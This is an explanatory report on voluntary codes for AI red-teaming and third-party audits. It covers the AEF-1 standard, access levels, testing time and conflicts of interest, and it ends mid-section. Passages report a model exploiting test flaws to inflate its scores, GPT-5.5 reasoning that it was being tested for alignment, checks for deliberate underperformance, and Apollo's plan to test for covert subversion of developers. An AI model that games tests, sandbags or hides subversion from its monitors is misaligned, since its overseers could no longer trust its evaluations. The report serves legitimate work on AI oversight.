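# Voluntary codes of conduct for AI red-teaming and third-party audits

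## What a voluntary audit code is

Companies that build artificial intelligence often let outsiders test their models, and sometimes let them check whether the company keeps its own safety promises. Few laws require either, and the rules for this work come mostly from public pledges, private contracts, company policies and standards that the testers write for themselves. A voluntary code is a written set of rules that an organisation adopts although no statute requires it to. A voluntary audit code sets out how much outside testers and auditors get to see, how independent they must be, what they may publish and how they must behave while trying to make a model fail. Most such codes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

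### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

Suppose a frontier developer is a few weeks from releasing a new model, and its staff worry that the model knows enough biology to help somebody make a dangerous virus. The company's published safety policy commits it to testing every new model for dangerous biological knowledge and holding back any model that scores above a certain line until the safeguards against misuse work.

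The company brings in an outside biology tester, who gives the model a long set of laboratory questions and compares its answers with those of trained virologists. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. SecureBio, a nonprofit, runs such evaluations on real models before their release. A low raw score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards make it refuse to answer, and the difference matters a lot if somebody can get past the safeguards. In a report on one pre-release model, SecureBio corrected its comparisons for refusals because two other models declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the test sets, yet scored higher than the new model on the questions they did answer.

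In red-teaming, people or tools deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A biology tester, for example, might pose as a student or split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, and keep trying until the model answers or time runs out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats red-teaming as one method of evaluation among several, as does this report. It differs from a question set, which measures how the model usually performs, because a red-teamer may need only one success.

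The auditor in the example works from records and never has to ask the model about viruses. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests its policy promised, whether it ran them on the version it is about to release or on an earlier one, and whether the executive whom the policy puts in charge saw the biology tester's report before approving the release. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public evidence to check a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and strongly emphasizes the non-public evidence: model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Without such evidence, an auditor could do little more than compare the company's public documents with one another.

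The tester and the auditor can reach opposite verdicts about the same release. The tester may find that the model is nearly useless to someone trying to make a virus, while the auditor finds that the company skipped half its own tests. Or the auditor may find that the company did everything it had promised, but that it had promised too little. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors measure companies against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as their own policies, which would catch some of the weak promises. Both verdicts also go out of date quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

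In practice people use the words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, also speaks of third-party assessments, but usefully distinguishes two kinds. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow, which is close to an audit. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods, as the biology tester does.

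This looseness makes it unclear what a pledge requires. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page commitment on controls and audits. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Either a week of virology questions or a months-long inspection of a company's records might satisfy that wording.

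### Four degrees of legal force

Codes also differ in what happens to somebody who ignores them.

**A bare pledge** is a public promise backed only by the promiser's reputation, such as the White House Accord. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Accord carries no legal weight, although President Trump called it "morally binding". If the developer in the example had signed the Accord and then shut out every outside tester, the testers could not have sued over it. An earlier set of White House pledges had the same gap. Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact outline of how the government could hold companies to them.

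**A pledge written into a contract** is easier to enforce because either party can sue if the other breaks it. For example, a developer might promise a biology tester ten working days with the model, and the tester might promise to keep the model's details secret. Other people usually can't sue, and may not even know what the two agreed. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically give outsiders access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. A contract can also work against the public interest, since a broad secrecy clause can stop the person who knows what went wrong from disclosing it.

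A law can recognise a voluntary code without requiring companies to follow it. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025. No company has to sign the Code, but the EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and following the Code is one accepted way to meet them. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the Code requires signatories to get an independent assessment in some situations.

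**A legal duty** exists where a statute requires the conduct itself, names who checks it, or penalises its absence. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and New York City passed one in 2021 for AI tools that employers use in hiring. The New York law is a reason not to rank codes by legal force alone. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

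Rules that require independent evaluation of AI are still unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions on AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count in both groups because the instrument offers a choice. Even the 30 draw heavily on older rules. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the strongest evaluation duties come from central bank guidance that extends ordinary supplier management to AI by requiring licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

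This report mainly covers bare pledges and contracts, because most outside access to frontier developers' unreleased models and internal records still depends on them.

### The parties and what they want

The developer in the example has no obvious reason to let outsiders in. It could refuse, and they may find something embarrassing two weeks before the launch.

Developers agree to outside audits partly because they need help. Frontier Model Forum members see outside assessment as a way to gain confidence in their safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. A company full of software engineers may well have few virologists, for example. Developers also face outside demand for proof. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to verify that the safeguards a company promises exist. Firms have long invited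 inspection out of self-interest. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now certifies cars and medical devices.

Companies may also have a political motive, since those that expect regulation may prefer to draft the first version of the rules themselves. NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly. Eastland described the White House Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules.

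Developers also give up less control than it might seem when they invite outside assessment. According to Brundage and colleagues, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. This is probably the most important fact about voluntary scrutiny, because that control makes developers willing to be assessed but also gives outsiders reason to doubt the results. Some developers have still given assessors broad access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents at work inside the companies.

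Third-party evaluators, meaning any organisations outside the developer that carry out evaluations or audits, want a code mainly as protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a small nonprofit asks for more time or for the right to publish, a developer can give its access to a less demanding rival. The developer loses that option if all evaluators insist on the same minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, gives a fair picture of what evaluators would put in such a minimum. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The letter calls for them to have full editorial control and a direct line to the company's board, with limits on secrecy agreements and protection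 from lawsuits or loss of funding when their findings are unflattering.

A developer, a charitable foundation or a government may pay the evaluator. Many evaluators are small, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that they can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they judge. A foundation that pays to prevent this can use a code to let readers see who funded what.

Governments take part through technical institutes such as UK AISI. These institutes want evidence about new models, preferably before release, and also run their own tests, often jointly. Taking part does not always give an institute control over the testing. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work. There is no record of Kenya running a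 model. An institute in that position wants a code to settle who designs the tests and who controls the testing infrastructure, as well as who takes part.

The public has the most at stake but sees the least of how AI models are tested. It usually gets a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. NPR found that these reports can give little detail about how the developer reached the results. Publishing more would help only up to a point, because some of the missing details are legitimately confidential and others mean little to a non-specialist. The public therefore needs someone trustworthy to examine them on its behalf. The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

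### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The most developed code from evaluators is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the open letter, published it on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists AEF-1's first three authors as Conrad Stosz (Transluce's head of governance), Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster.

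*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical reading of the document, describes it as about 19 pages long with two working parts. The first is a set of numbered conditions that ought to be true of an independent evaluation, such as that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The second is a checklist that turns the conditions into questions, which an evaluator answers afresh for each evaluation. The biology tester in the example would fill in one checklist for this model and another for the next, and the answers might well differ, because the developer might allow more time or better access the second time.

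AEF-1 tests single evaluations, so an organisation cannot earn a lasting badge from it. Adan and colleagues say its purpose is to establish whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. They also consider the standard limited because it presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing.

The checklist is a form of disclosure, in which the evaluator answers questions about its own work and no outsider certifies the answers. It can still reveal details that a system card need not contain. According to NPR, SecureBio's disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model recorded that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the release and that SecureBio got four. AEF-1 could not have made OpenAI provide the fifth day, because SecureBio, not OpenAI, had promised to follow the standard.

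In every model assessment, SecureBio now follows principles that expand on AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum also counts METR and Transluce among the early adopters. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI under the AI Act, has endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

### The main codes in order

The current series of codes began in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external testing before release. Eight more joined that September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers pledged to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation. Twelve companies then published safety frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared. The auditor in the example holds a developer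 to a policy of this kind. The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025 and AEF-1 that December. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The evaluators' open letter came out on 18 September, and eleven days later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that in early December the six agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month but set no date for the auditors to finish.

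## Rules on scope, access and time for evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House Accord still have to agree with their auditors on what the auditors will examine, how much they will see and how long they will have. Every outside evaluation involves a similar negotiation, and three documents offer guidance on it. Evaluators wrote AEF-1. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, and expressly sets no standard. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws on the company's experience with outside testers. The three documents agree on a good deal, but only AEF-1 gives a figure for how long evaluators should have.

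### Agreeing the question

The developer in the earlier example wants to know whether its new model could help somebody make a virus. That question is too loose to test, because the answer depends on the model's safeguards and on the user's software and patience. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators state which claim a test supports, and it separates three kinds. A capability claim describes the most a model can do when the tester tries hard to draw it out. A safeguard claim describes how well the protections hold against a particular kind of attacker. A comparison describes how several models perform under equal conditions. Giving every model the same simple tools makes a comparison fair, but it can understate what each model would do for a skilled user with better tools.

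The Frontier Model Forum bases the role of outside evaluators on what the developer needs. An outsider can confirm the developer's own tests, apply independent methods, or supplement the company's staff, for example by designing biology tests for a team with no biologists. The Forum suggests that a narrow confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might need independent testing too. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but it requires someone to judge how close the model is, and in the Forum's account developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. A developer that underestimated how close its model was to a threshold would then also order too little testing.

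AEF-1's conditions on analytic autonomy give evaluators more control. SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, meets them by choosing its own methods and controlling the analysis and write-up. This protects the evaluator once work begins, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator and the AI developer agreed on a question worth asking. AEF-1 bases the required access on the characteristics being evaluated, so limited access can be enough when the question is modest.

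### Obtaining the model

SecureBio, the biology tester, asks for two versions of the model. One is as close as possible to what the developer will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, because that is what ordinary users will use. The other has no safety filters or safety training, and shows what someone could get out of the model after defeating the safeguards.

AEF-1 requires, in general terms, "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum is less enthusiastic about access to unprotected versions. For an open-ended assessment, it thinks a representative version and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". OpenAI focuses on the report, which should name the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and its safeguards.

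*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AEF-1 and the EU's Code of Practice for not specifying when an evaluator needs each kind of access, and offers a taxonomy to fill the gap. Its main concern is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

False negatives are most likely when an evaluator has no access before release and must test the public product. The product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any problems the evaluator does find will be in a model that is already public.

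With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but can't look inside it. What the evaluator can learn depends on which version of the model they test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from June 2026, describes a test of whether OpenAI's model could design dangerous DNA sequences that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The version meant for launch refused the task, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing about the model's underlying ability. A "railfree" version, with neither filters nor trained refusals, set a new high score and evaded a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. The method was already known, and SecureBio considered it inconvenient for a real attacker.

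One safeguard can also hide the failure of another. OpenAI trains its models to refuse hazardous requests and also uses classifiers, separate programs that block such requests. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused every request on the DNA-screening task. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although previous pre-release models had refused 100%. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The weakness would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers or if OpenAI switched them off for trusted customers, and evaluators could not have found it by testing only the production version.

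Even with a model without guardrails, a tester may never find the prompt that brings out an ability. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, the scores from which the model picks its next word, which give a steadier measurement than a handful of sampled answers. White-box access covers the whole system, including activations (the numbers the model computes as it works) and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. A white-box tester can check whether a little extra training turns a model that seems ignorant of virology into one that isn't. A grey-box tester can't run that check, and may miss an ability that somebody with a stolen copy of the model could restore. White-box tests are still limited to the dangers that somebody thinks to look for.

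Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of model access with documents to form three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the external evaluators' results. The recommendations are sensible but slightly circular, since a developer may need a deep evaluation to find out that a supposedly minor update wasn't minor.

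### Obtaining documents and staff time

The biology tester could do a lot with the model alone, but would choose better tests after reading the developer's internal results. Charnock and colleagues list training data, deployment settings, internal test results and details of the safeguards among the useful records. These records can help an outsider find gaps in the company's testing. Without them, the tester may spend a short visit repeating the company's tests and never reach the area the company neglected.

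The Frontier Model Forum accepts that an outsider who repeats a developer's test needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the prompts and scoring rules. It also wants evaluators to receive "only the minimum information necessary". A developer applying this principle decides what the evaluator needs, whereas SecureBio, in applying AEF-1, judges for itself whether its access was sufficient and states in its public report when it fell short. The two standards might otherwise be equivalent as written, since both call for enough access to do the job.

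OpenAI gives evaluators reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning, where they need them to assess deception. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI systems that scheme against their developers, used these traces in a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It led the model to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. Correct answers are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model suspected a test, and without the traces Apollo would have had only the answers to judge by.

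By November 2026, OpenAI was offering a few evaluators considerably more access than this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

### What an auditor can conclude

More access should let an auditor draw firmer conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what access an evaluator received.

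AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In the example, the auditor could conclude that the model did poorly on the virology questions, assuming the company supplied the version it said it did.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public evidence, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The auditor might check release records to confirm the model version and ask whether staff were already using a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

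AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor at these levels would take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may catch carelessness and broken promises, but a reader still has to assume that the company did not deliberately deceive the auditor.

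At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For example, an auditor's conclusion about the virology model would lapse if the developer replaced the safeguards the auditor had examined.

### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because evaluators with more access can leak more. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. Careful analysis of log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. A tester who learns how the safety classifiers fail has information that would help an attacker, and a malicious tester could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

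They think leaks are unlikely and that developers can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself. Their accounts can expire automatically and give access only to the files a task requires, while logs record who viewed what. The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team under a strict secrecy agreement. These measures take staff time, so Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison at the company and standard terms that don't have to be renegotiated for each evaluation.

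More elaborate tools could let evaluators test a model in depth without exposing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools must probably become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them at scale. Work on the problem continues, some of it with developers' support. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts and on three workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held in late 2025. Google backed the project.

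Evaluators also have secrets to protect, a problem that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes as often overlooked. If a developer sees an evaluator's virology questions, it can train its next model on them, which makes them useless as a test. SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. It also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't work on particular questions. Evaluators' secrets can also be protected by technical means. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

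### Running the tests

An evaluator with excellent access can still get the wrong answer, and OpenAI's guidance is the most detailed of the three on this problem. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one.

The budget matters just as much. When UK AISI raised the allowance in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. In the biology example, a tester who stops after a few cheap attempts has measured only how much the model helps an attacker with little money. For models that succeed only occasionally, OpenAI suggests that reports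 also consider the expected cost of each success, since a 5% success rate can still be a serious risk if attempts cost almost nothing.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. OpenAI wants evaluators to check every assessment for such shortcuts, as well as for refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance, and to explain how each affected the score.

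The Frontier Model Forum addresses some of the same points, and adds that red-teamers may benefit from a list of weaknesses the developer already knows about, so they don't spend time rediscovering them. OpenAI's approach is in some tension with the autonomy that AEF-1 requires, because the company advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The advice is probably good, since OpenAI knows its models best, and SecureBio reported taking OpenAI's suggestions while keeping control of its methods. Evaluators would have more reason to worry if a developer allowed only its preferred set-up.

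### Finishing before release

Evaluators seldom have enough time for all this work. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that independent assessments often take substantial time, but names no minimum. OpenAI wants reports to state how long the model had to work on the tasks, which is useful but doesn't show how much time the evaluator had.

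SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. Four days is a fifth of the time that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. According to NPR, the four days fell within six calendar days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It disclosed all of this alongside AEF-1's figure, so readers can see the shortfall and treat any reassuring result with suitable caution.

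Other evaluators have also had little time to test models. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

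Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access requires employees to oversee the visitors for longer and can interfere with the launch date. But it also lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. SecureBio's later assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests how a few extra weeks can help. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The assessment took 15 weekdays, still short of 20, but that was long enough for SecureBio to find the missing refusals, for OpenAI to respond, and for SecureBio to test the result. With only the four business days of the earlier Astra assessment, SecureBio might have found the problem but would have had little chance to check the repair.

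An evaluator could refuse to work on such short notice. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure evaluators face over future access, since they may fear they won't be invited back after a harsh report. The same fear would make it hard to insist on 20 days, especially when a developer could release the model with less outside testing.

### Which claims to audit

More time and access help only if the auditor knows what to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, objected in September 2026 that there are not yet standard safety claims to audit. The objection is reasonable because an auditor can verify whether a developer kept a promise to test for dangerous biological knowledge, but has nothing definite to check when a developer states that a model is safe or well aligned. Two auditors could examine the same company under the White House Accord, choose different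 meanings of "safe" and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, part of the November 2026 agreements, offers a partial answer. It starts from written claims that evidence can support or contradict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the plan, under which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company would notice. The plan divides this into four claims:

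- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Each claim calls for different evidence. Apollo can check the claim about training by searching training data for cases in which a model earned a reward for getting around its overseers. A single clear attempt in OpenAI's internal logs would disprove the claim about internal use. Proving that claim is harder, because a model that can hide what it is doing could leave clean logs. If the claim about detection fails, the evidence for good behaviour inside the company therefore becomes much weaker too. The claim about evaluations depends on what counts as "strong", which in turn depends on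 the harness, the budget and the time available.

Apollo's design addresses Cotra's point for one company and one kind of danger. The claims will become standard only if other developers accept them, and a developer that writes its own claims can still choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess.

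## Rules on independence and conflicts of interest

OpenAI chose Apollo to work inside the company for four months and can then decide whether to have it back. Apollo may still do excellent work, but readers of its reports will want to know what else it stands to gain or lose from OpenAI. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement. An evaluator with a conflict can still reach the right answer, but readers usually can't check the answer for themselves, which is the main reason rules on conflicts matter.

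### How evaluators come to depend on developers

If the developer in the earlier example pays the biology tester a single fee, it may not matter much. But Koivula and Tlaie warn about evaluators that come to rely on regular contracts from one company, since a harsh report then puts next year's salaries at risk. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how this went wrong in finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If someone at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for laxity came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this.

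Some evaluators refuse fees but accept free computing. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR would have to buy its own or do less work.

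A conflict of interest can arise when a developer owns part of the evaluator or the evaluator's staff own shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie consider the staff's shares a particular risk because some of the people with the right skills come from AI companies, and they usually can't sell their equity for some time after they get it. A developer's competitor may also own part of the evaluator, which would give the evaluator a reason to be too harsh. The evaluator may also have other business with the developer, such as selling consulting services that use the developer's models.

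Personal ties are harder to see from outside. The biology tester may have worked for the developer last year, may hope to work there next year, or may have a sister who works there. A charitable donor whose fortune consists of shares in AI companies can also create a tie that the tester hardly thinks about. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, and that the next wave of such funding depends on two stock-market listings.

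The hope of being invited back affects even an evaluator that takes no money from anyone. For example, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio has limited access to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Even if Anthropic intends to judge only the quality of the work, SecureBio has a reason to want Anthropic to like its review.

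### What AEF-1 forbids, and what it leaves to disclosure

AEF-1 addresses these ties mainly in two conditions. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist adds specific questions about some of them. Bak-Coleman reviewed these clauses for gaps in December 2026. The table lists the clauses he quotes and the omissions he found.

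| Tie | Treatment in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Section 2.2 forbids it |
| The developer pays the evaluator, gives it free computing or does other business with it | Section 2.2 forbids it only if it amounts to financial control; section 2.4 requires disclosure of any potential conflict |
| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | Section 2.4(3) requires disclosure |
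| Evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Section 2.4(5) requires disclosure |
| A spouse or dependant directly holds shares | Section 2.4 requires disclosure |
| Staff recently worked or consulted for the developer, or are discussing a job there | No specific question |
| A sibling, parent or friend has a stake | No specific question |
| The evaluator's donors hold shares in AI companies | No specific question |
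| The evaluator hopes for future access | No specific question |

AEF-1 forbids very little. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an invented evaluator who co-founded the company he is testing. He has given his shares to his sister, who still runs the company, and he takes money from a charity belonging to their father, whom the siblings had asked to invest. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman points out that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

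He is right about the prompts, but the general duty in section 2.4 still applies, and an honest evaluator would find it hard to read it and disclose nothing. However, a general duty leaves the decision to the person with the conflict, who may sincerely believe that the tie doesn't matter. A specific question is harder to avoid because the evaluator must either mention the tie or give a false answer.

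Section 2.4(5) covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company "simultaneously", and Bak-Coleman's three real cases about employment show why that limit matters. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR did tell readers about the talks, though, in the list of disclosures that Bak-Coleman cites. His other METR case is more damaging. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job. In the third case, someone who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

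Scientific journals solved most of this problem long ago by setting a look-back period, the span of time for which authors must disclose ties. *PNAS*, a general science journal, uses the 48 months before submission. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers most relationships over the past 36 months and support for the work itself since planning began. Someone who left OpenAI a year ago would have to declare that job under either rule, but AEF-1's employment question has no look-back period.

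Declaring an old job takes almost no effort, and readers can discount it. They may have reason to, because three years is a long time in AI, and an old job may have little effect on anybody's judgement if the company has since replaced its models and much of its staff. A look-back period would not reveal talks about a future job, so AEF-1 would need another question for those.

Bak-Coleman's criticism of the rule on control also holds. Section 2.2 covers only control by the developer under test, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking the rule. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A tie to a company counts as a conflict if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the debate but may not vote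 on the recommendations the tie affects. AEF-1 could bar control by competitors by adding a few words to section 2.2. Keeping people with conflicts of interest out of the final judgement would take more thought, since a small evaluator may have only one specialist in a subject.

He also complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and that about a third are to its authors' own work. This is a fair point, given how much research on conflicts of interest exists in medicine. His comparison between AEF-1's 19 pages and the medical editors' single page is less fair, because AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods.

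An evaluator's hope of future access to a developer's models is the hardest conflict of interest to address. Almost every evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has this conflict, so declaring it would not help readers distinguish one evaluator from another. Only the developer can remove it, for example by promising access to several future models before the evaluator reports on the first.

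### The objection to the funders

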